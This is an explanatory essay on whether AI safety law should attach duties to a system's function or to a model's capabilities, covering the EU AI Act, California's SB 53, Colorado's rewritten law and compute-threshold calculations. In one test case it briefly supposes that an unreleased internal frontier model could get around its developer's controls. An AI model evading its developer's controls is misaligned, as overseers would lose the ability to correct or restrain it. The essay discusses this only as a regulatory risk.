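# Should AI safety obligations attach to the functions a system serves or to a model's capabilities?

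## What can a safety obligation attach to?

AI safety law requires people to test, secure, document or hold back AI so that it does not cause serious harm. Its drafters can decide whom to cover by the function a system serves, in which case the obligations fall on anyone whose software screens job applicants, supports medical care or helps run a power grid. They can also place the obligations on whoever builds the most capable models, whatever people use those models for. The boundary of what a law covers is its perimeter, and the fact that puts someone inside that boundary is the trigger.

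Legislators have attached safety obligations to both functions and capabilities. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, which depends largely on their use, and sorts general-purpose models by capability. The chapter on models was added during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, regardless of how the models are used.

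Legislators routinely set thresholds like these, where different rules apply above a fixed value of some quantity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a state working group, gives American examples. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping rules. Because most risks vary continuously, any threshold will be a poor fit for some cases near it.

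### The trigger and the duty

Legislators also have to decide what an obligation requires once it applies. Debates about AI law often confuse this with what triggers the obligation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the two in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They point out that a statute could apply to any developer that has trained a single model above some size, and then regulate the developer's conduct as a whole, including matters that have little to do with that model, such as detecting insider threats.

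SB 53 comes close to this design. Whether it applies depends mostly on numerical thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as multiplications. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Many of those duties concern company procedure, and nobody could infer them from the compute threshold. The developer must publish a framework describing its internal governance, how it protects unreleased models against theft and how it handles risks from its own internal use of them. It must give employees an anonymous channel for raising safety concerns. It must also send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

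Whether the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply depends largely on a system's use, but some of their requirements could be mistaken for rules about models. A tool for selecting job applicants counts as high-risk because of its purpose, and the rules for tools of that kind apply from December 2027. *Article 9* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires testing before the system reaches the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has defined in advance. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds technical requirements for robustness. Where appropriate, these include measures against data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

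Testing duties can follow from a compute trigger too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that when a general-purpose model exceeds the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and secure it. Quite different triggers can therefore lead to similar duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in the narrower field of frontier AI, where laws and commitments largely agree on what developers should do but disagree on what to govern.

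Once the trigger and subject of a duty are settled, its wording can still be broad or specific. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a broad principle, that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must evaluate them under a prescribed protocol. Someone who dislikes an AI law may be objecting to the duty itself, in which case changing the trigger would not help.

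### Four candidate triggers

A function trigger imposes obligations based on the service or decision the AI supports. Applying it doesn't require measuring the technology, but somebody has to determine what the system is for, and a system that does many things may not have a single purpose.

A compute trigger counts the operations used in training. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, which makes it convenient for planning and enforcement. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on a proxy for a proxy easily drift from their purpose.

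A capability trigger removes one of those layers by testing what the model can do, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares this to American product-safety law, which uses laboratory tests to limit the lead in children's products. Lead is much easier to measure than a model's capabilities, however. A developer can run the decisive tests only after the model exists, and the results may not establish how much harm to expect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore proposes thresholds for misuse that combine indicators such as benchmark scores with the conditions under which the developer releases the model.

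A company trigger depends on facts about the developer, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. SB 53 uses revenue as a second condition on top of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company itself the main target of regulation.

The camps in the dispute divide along these lines. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, has argued for regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* makes a related case. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead argues for duties on developers of highly capable models, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and misuse is hard to prevent after release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports Ng's argument but holds that developers are better placed to act than users, since they can change the training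 data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Ball and Ramakrishnan want obligations to attach primarily to large developers, and only secondarily to uses or models.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The argument about who is better placed to act depends on who controls which part of the technology. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. When ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 was the model and ChatGPT was the system. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) similarly describes models as components that need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems.

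The provider is the person or company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, so someone asking a chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer. If an AI laboratory licenses a general-purpose model to a software firm, which builds a recruitment tool and sells it to a supermarket chain, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket is the deployer. Only the laboratory knows in detail how it trained the model, and only the supermarket sees which applicants it turns away, so a company given the wrong duty may be unable to carry it out.

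Courts and regulators already have to distinguish between a model and the system built on it when they assign responsibility. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over AlienChat, a companion app, in which the court held the app's developers responsible for obscene output, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn that output from the model. They also recount how Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, which changed the system but may have left the data embedded in the model.

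Drafters do not always distinguish "model" from "system". In SB 53, the California Legislature defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", in language close to the EU's definition of an AI system. The slip probably does little harm in SB 53, because the compute threshold largely determines which models the law covers. But it could decide a case under a law that gave model providers and system providers different duties.

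### How a perimeter fails

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), drawing on the literature on regulation, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that should be covered. A definition can be both. For example, Schuett considers defining AI as systems able to achieve goals, which would include a program that plays games but exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

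Those terms describe the misfit without explaining how it came about. Under-inclusion in particular has three causes, and they call for different repairs.

The first cause is evasion, in which a regulated party changes the form of what it does to avoid a rule, while the risk stays much the same. A developer might stop training just short of a compute threshold, or a software firm might relabel a tool that ranks applicants as one that only organises their files. Financial regulators know this pattern. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that rules that meaningfully constrain firms put them at a disadvantage against those just outside the regulatory perimeter, so business moves outside it. This can happen without bad faith, since customers may simply choose the better price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*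 describes how reforms after the financial crisis made banks safer, but much of the risk moved to markets that bank supervisors see less clearly.

A fixed threshold can also become obsolete and stop tracking risk, even if nobody tries to evade it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines this possibility for rules that assume capability comes mainly from the scale of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. If developers find other ways to reach the same capability, the old threshold will no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

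An outdated threshold can also cover too much, because computing gets cheaper and a line meant for a few giant models may come to cover ordinary products. California's legislators dealt with both problems while amending SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The second condition kept the bill from missing efficient but powerful models. The final version covered only models that exceeded that figure *and* cost over $100 million to train, which excluded models that were cheap to train.

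A coverage gap is a risk that fell outside an obligation's scope from the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and loses it to a foreign state, which then builds its own models. Duties that apply only to the properties of the developer's models would not cover that risk. Some gaps are deliberate. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left them for future legislation.

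Counting affiliated companies together can deter one kind of evasion, and letting a regulator change the threshold can slow its obsolescence. Neither measure helps with a coverage gap, which requires a different or additional trigger.

### Four test cases

Arguments about which systems an obligation should cover quickly become vague without specific examples. The four systems below are invented but plausible, and each fits at least one trigger easily and another awkwardly.

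The first is a small hiring model. A recruitment firm trained it on past applications to score and rank new applicants. It can do nothing else, and training it took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model. Still, if it marks down older applicants or women, it may do so thousands of times before anyone notices.

Many people describe their symptoms to a general chatbot and ask it for medical advice, even though its provider markets it for writing, study and everyday questions and tells them to see a doctor about their health. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This leaves open whether a foreseeable use that the provider disclaims makes the chatbot a medical system. The Act also addresses reasonably foreseeable misuse, but in the European Commission's text of Article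 9, that concept shapes the duties for systems that already count as high-risk.

The third case is an unreleased frontier model that only its developer uses. Staff use it to write code and run experiments for developing the next model. It could still be stolen or get around its developer's controls. Recital 97 handles such a model awkwardly. It exempts a provider's own model from the model duties when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

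The last example is a specialised biology model that a research group trains on genetic sequences, using far less compute than a general chatbot needs. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, but it can suggest changes that would make a virus more dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for models of this kind. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, while the threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

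## How does the law regulate AI by function?

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the most comprehensive regulation of AI by function. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout development, compile detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. Deployers have lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. Providers of systems outside the high-risk category have almost none of these obligations.

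Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which excludes software that only carries out rules a person wrote. The provider then identifies the system's intended purpose and checks it against the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

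### Regulated products

Under *Article 6* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the product route covers an AI system that is a product regulated by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, only if those laws require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys, and the European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Legislators were relying on product regulators' earlier judgments about which goods are dangerous enough to need outside assessment.

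In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component. A program that predicts which floor a lift should wait on would probably no longer count, while one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger still would. The purpose a provider gives a component determines whether it has a safety function. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, however the provider describes it.

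The 2026 regulation also exempted machinery from almost all of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of factory robots will then find its AI duties in the same law as its other safety duties.

### Listed uses and the exception for minor tasks

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. It lists only particular uses within each area. For example, it includes software that filters job applications but not software that books meeting rooms for the personnel department.

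A system on the list can still escape through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
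- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling roughly means evaluating people's personal characteristics automatically. A provider that relies on the exception must still document its reasons and register the system, although the 2026 regulation shortened the registration form.

In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly. The blog Data Protection Report explains that a provider cannot qualify for the exception merely by requiring human involvement, because that does not change the system's purpose. The blog also collects the draft's hiring examples, in which small differences in the task change the legal result.

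| What the hiring tool does | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or matches them to jobs | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers | High-risk |
| Targets job adverts using browsing patterns and many user characteristics | High-risk |
| Writes a job description and works out the qualifications needed | Not a narrow procedural task |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has listed | May be exempt as a narrow procedural task |
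| Extracts information from CVs, or schedules interviews | Exempt, but the provider must register it |
| Checks job descriptions for discriminatory wording | Not high-risk |

The small hiring model is therefore clearly high-risk. It is an AI system because it infers scores from applications. It is not a regulated product, but recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the draft gives ranking applicants as an example of a high-risk use. The exception does not apply, because scoring people on their work history is profiling. The model is high-risk even though training it took very little compute and a recruiter makes the final choice.

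### Intended purpose

The hiring model is unusually easy to classify because it has only one purpose. A general chatbot can draft a poem, mark an exam or rank job applicants, and its provider may not have had any of these uses specifically in mind.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system's purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing or examples promoted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut because many providers openly advertise their products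 for recruitment or legal research.

The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

The chatbot that people ask for medical advice is probably not high-risk as a source of that advice, however many people use it as one. Annex III does not list advice to someone at home about a rash. Its nearest entries cover sorting emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. The chatbot would have to qualify through the product route, as a medical device, but EU medical device law also classifies products by the manufacturer's intended purpose, and this provider disclaims medical use. The disclaimer would carry much less legal weight if the provider's adverts showed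 someone photographing a rash and getting a diagnosis.

The same chatbot could still be high-risk because it can rank job applicants. If the provider promotes it for almost any use without excluding this one, the draft guidelines would count recruitment among its purposes. The provider would then owe high-risk duties because of a use that most of its customers never think of, even though the medical advice they do ask for would not trigger any. Providers might be able to evade these duties with better disclaimers.

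### Users who become providers

Suppose a hospital sets up the chatbot to sort patients arriving at its emergency department. The provider never intended this use, but it is on the Annex III list. Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's edition, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, as does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The hospital, originally a deployer, now has to document and test the system as if it had developed it.

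A company can become a provider without noticing. Data Protection Report gives the example of a firm that uses a general-purpose tool to build an agent for sifting CVs, and advises deployers to prevent such accidents with policies and, ideally, technical controls. Prevention is harder when an agent takes on new tasks as it works, because its purpose may change without anyone deciding to change it.

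The chatbot's developer stops being the provider of the hospital's version, but it normally has to help the hospital. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A developer that doesn't cooperate can be fined. However, the developer has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The hospital could then have a provider's duties for a system that the developer doesn't have to explain under that provision. A separate paragraph offers some protection by requiring suppliers of models or components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access they will give.

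CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that these rules can draw companies outside the high-risk areas into helping others comply, and calls for clearer limits on these companies' obligations. Rules based on function can therefore reach developers of general-purpose AI through their customers.

### The delay

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

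A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Older systems get further relief. The duties apply to a hiring tool lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly, and until then the provider can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

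### Consequential decisions in Texas and Colorado

American state legislators have mostly based AI rules on the kind of decision a system influences. They call a decision "consequential" if it affects someone's access to things like jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care, or the terms on which they get them.

Texas' HB 1709, which legislators considered until mid-March 2025 but did not enact, shows how broad this design can be. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have applied to developers, distributors and business users of both specialised and general-purpose AI, except small businesses. They would have had to write risk management plans and algorithmic impact assessments (analyses of the harm a system might do) for every use of AI in a decision that could materially affect a consumer's access to such services and opportunities. The bill defined "decision" broadly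 enough to include minor choices on the way to the final one.

Colorado enacted a law of this kind in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required organisations that deployed high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, and it included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that critics immediately objected to its broad scope, the burden on businesses adopting AI and uncertainty over how to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

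The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the technology must process personal data and generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or classifications. The small hiring model fits this description, so the law would cover an employer in Colorado that relied on its rankings.

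Colorado's new law has a narrower scope and imposes fewer duties than the 2024 law it replaced. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it drops impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it also drops the duty to prevent discrimination. An applicant whom the model marks down for her age may learn that software was involved and get a human review, but the statute no longer requires anyone to check beforehand whether the model marks down older applicants in general. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

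SB 26-189 is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### Duties attached to essential services

Infrastructure law can regulate AI by function without mentioning AI. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health and drinking water. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations, so the duties depend on both the service and the provider's size. These organisations must manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

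An electricity company owes these duties whether it forecasts demand with a spreadsheet, a small model or the most capable model available. If it switches from one to another, it is still regulated and must reassess its risks. Nobody has to decide whether the software counts as AI or what its developer intended, which avoids most of the difficulties with the chatbot.

NIS2 aims to keep networks secure and services running, so an operator could comply and still use a secure, reliable model that makes poor decisions about whose power to cut first. The AI Act comes closer to addressing those decisions, since Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A grid operator may therefore have duties under NIS2 because of the service it runs and under the AI Act because of the job it gives a particular piece of software.

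### The argument that safety belongs to the application

People who want AI law to work this way usually rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Whether AI does harm depends on the context in which people use it.
2. The same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so nobody can judge its safety by examining the model alone.
3. The regulators of a sector know its dangers better than a general AI regulator would.
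4. Safety duties should therefore attach to uses.

Andrew Ng makes the first two points by comparing AI to an electric motor. The essay *How should AI be regulated?* quotes his view that safety is "a property of the application" rather than of the technology. A motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng thinks regulating those products makes more sense than regulating motors, and that holding motor makers liable for everything built with a motor would limit what anyone could build.

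Ng draws on *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that contains the best example for the second premise. A request for a persuasive email usually does not include the facts needed to determine whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so making the model refuse would also block marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that such refusals stop determined attackers, who can often find ways around them.

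Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the investment firm a16z, observes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that American lawmakers did not regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, but held people responsible for what they did with them. Similarly, someone who attacks another person with a hammer is liable for the attack, but no special law governs how to make hammers. Perault also argues that rules on model development would favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and do little to protect consumers from fraud or discrimination.

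Perault's approach and the EU's both count as regulating use. Perault mainly wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws against people who cause harm with AI, while the AI Act attaches duties to a hiring tool before it has harmed anyone. Someone could accept every premise above and still favor either approach.

Some of these advocates have money at stake. Ng has interests in several AI start-ups, and a16z invests in technology companies, including the start-ups that Perault says model regulation would hurt. These financial interests are a reason to check their claims about burdens on small developers, but they don't affect the argument about context. Narayanan, who is generally sceptical of the claims made for AI, reached a similar conclusion from a very different starting point.

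The first two premises are convincing for harms like unfair hiring. A program that ranks text by its resemblance to past examples is harmless when it sorts customer complaints, but can shut people out of work when it sorts job applicants. The premises are less convincing as a reason not to regulate the component. EU law sets safety requirements for many electric motors, to prevent shocks and fires, and further requirements for the machines that contain them. Regulators can therefore address some hazards in the motor and others in the dialysis machine.

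The EU's decision on machinery suggests that legislators find the third premise, about sector regulators, persuasive. But these regulators may not have expertise in AI, and Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training to build cases. People also use general chatbots across many sectors. A medical regulator may know exactly what is wrong with a chatbot's advice about a rash but have no power over the chatbot, because its provider did not intend it as a medical product.

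Even if all three premises hold, users may be unable to carry out the duties. A supermarket, for example, can't retrain a biased ranking tool. The AI Act partly solves this by placing most of the duties on the company that developed the tool, although the tool falls under the law because of how it is used. This arrangement doesn't help with risks that arise during training, before there is any use to regulate.

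### The burden on users

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use may be heavier than rules on model development, because they can reach far more people and activities. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, whereas almost any business might use one. Advocates of use-based rules often present them as the lighter option because they leave developers free to experiment.

Their main example is Texas' HB 1709, a bill that classed employment decisions as high-risk. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. The same could have been true if the business had used a language model to help draft the job description. Avoiding these results would have depended on judges finding them too absurd to enforce.

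Besides doing the paperwork, business users would have had to answer technical questions about AI systems that even experts find hard, and some might have given up on AI instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect others to leave every decision about AI to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain from a general-purpose technology mostly when its use spreads widely, which tends to happen through decentralised experiment.

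A defender of use-based law can reply that this is a complaint about drafting. A legislature can regulate hiring decisions without defining "decision" to include every small step towards one. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims. Colorado's new law applies only when AI materially influences the decision, and the EU exempts narrow procedural tasks. Under the Commission's draft, an employer could use a language model to turn its own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description without the system counting as high-risk.

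This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The Commission's draft does treat some targeted job adverts as high-risk, so the Texas example was less far-fetched than it sounds. In the EU, though, the heaviest duties would fall on the provider of the targeting system rather than on the employer. Narrow drafting also leaves businesses to work out whether the law covers them. An employer whose language model adds one qualification to a job description may have lost the exemption without realising it. Besides narrowing its drafting, Colorado lightened the burden by dropping the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination, the parts of the old law most likely to catch a biased hiring model before anyone used it.

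## How do compute thresholds work?

Under a compute threshold, a developer estimates how many operations it will use to train a model and compares the total with a figure in the law. By contrast, an employer may struggle to tell whether its hiring software is high-risk, because that depends on what the software is for.

Legislators chose training compute as the measure because models have tended to improve as developers used more of it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and researchers measure its errors as "loss". *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents data on 231 language models in which more compute generally went with lower loss. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws, and developers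 use them to forecast how well a larger model will perform.

A compute threshold can also support duties that apply during training, because developers know the compute figure early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that it would be too late to expect a developer to follow rules on handling its training data if it learned only after release that a law covered its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single figure, so regulators don't need a separate threshold for each.

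### The figures in force

Under the lowest EU threshold, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This figure comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so it does not bind the courts. The Commission based it on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, most of which took between 1 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft figure was ten times lower. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its original sample were academic or non-profit research projects, unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the 10^23 figure was still current in July 2026.

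The compute figure only indicates that a model may be general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model that does many different things well may be. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free, open-source models can skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

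The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The extra duties on testing and security then apply. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers budget for computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

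A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark scores or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The provider must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not justify an exemption, because the Commission believes that a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody must manage. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

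The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP today therefore has a better argument than it would have had in 2023, when fewer models used that much compute. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

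Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The European Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more operations. It acknowledges that few modifications so far are large enough to cross the limit. A company that crosses it usually has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

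California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The threshold is part of a definition rather than a presumption, so showing that a model is weak doesn't exempt its developer, and the state can't designate models below the threshold.

### A worked calculation

For large language models of the usual design, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

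training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

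EU law presumes that the invented model has systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. In California, it is not a frontier model, because its training used only about a third of the compute that SB 53 requires. To reach California's threshold on the same 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. Real models also fall between the two thresholds. For example, Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain Llama 3 405B.

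The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter to process every token, but some models use only a fraction of them for each token. If that fraction were a tenth, training on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would fall below both thresholds despite having 400 billion parameters.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying together the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed would take about 53 days.

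Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size could change the result for a model estimated at 9 × 10^24, but not for the 400-billion-parameter model, which would be well above the EU line even at 2.5 × 10^25.

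Under the rule on modified models, a company that modifies this model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that used just over 10^25 FLOP would therefore not normally become a provider, even though the same compute would create a presumption of systemic risk for a new model.

### What counts as training

The formula covers a single training run, but developers also use compute to prepare data, run experiments and improve the model afterwards. A recital to the AI Act counts the compute used for work intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission interprets this as covering all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

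| What the developer used the compute for | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the final model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples it later discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters it merges into the final one | Yes |
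| Training a larger model for the final one to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model to score the final model's answers | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Testing the model | No |

SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It has no specific rule for synthetic data.

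Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can more than double the total. Suppose that another model with 400 billion parameters generated half of the 15 trillion tokens in the worked example, and that the developer kept only one in every ten tokens it generated. That model would have generated 75 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so this adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP and raises the EU total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25. If the same data were publicly accessible, the total would stay at 3.6 × 10^25. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public data, but as a result two identical models can have very different totals.

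Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. They would count the compute used for self-play, because the moves were useful mainly for training that program, but not the compute used to produce a standard dataset that could train many different models. Their test is therefore narrower than the Commission's, which covers private synthetic data even if the developer could reuse it.

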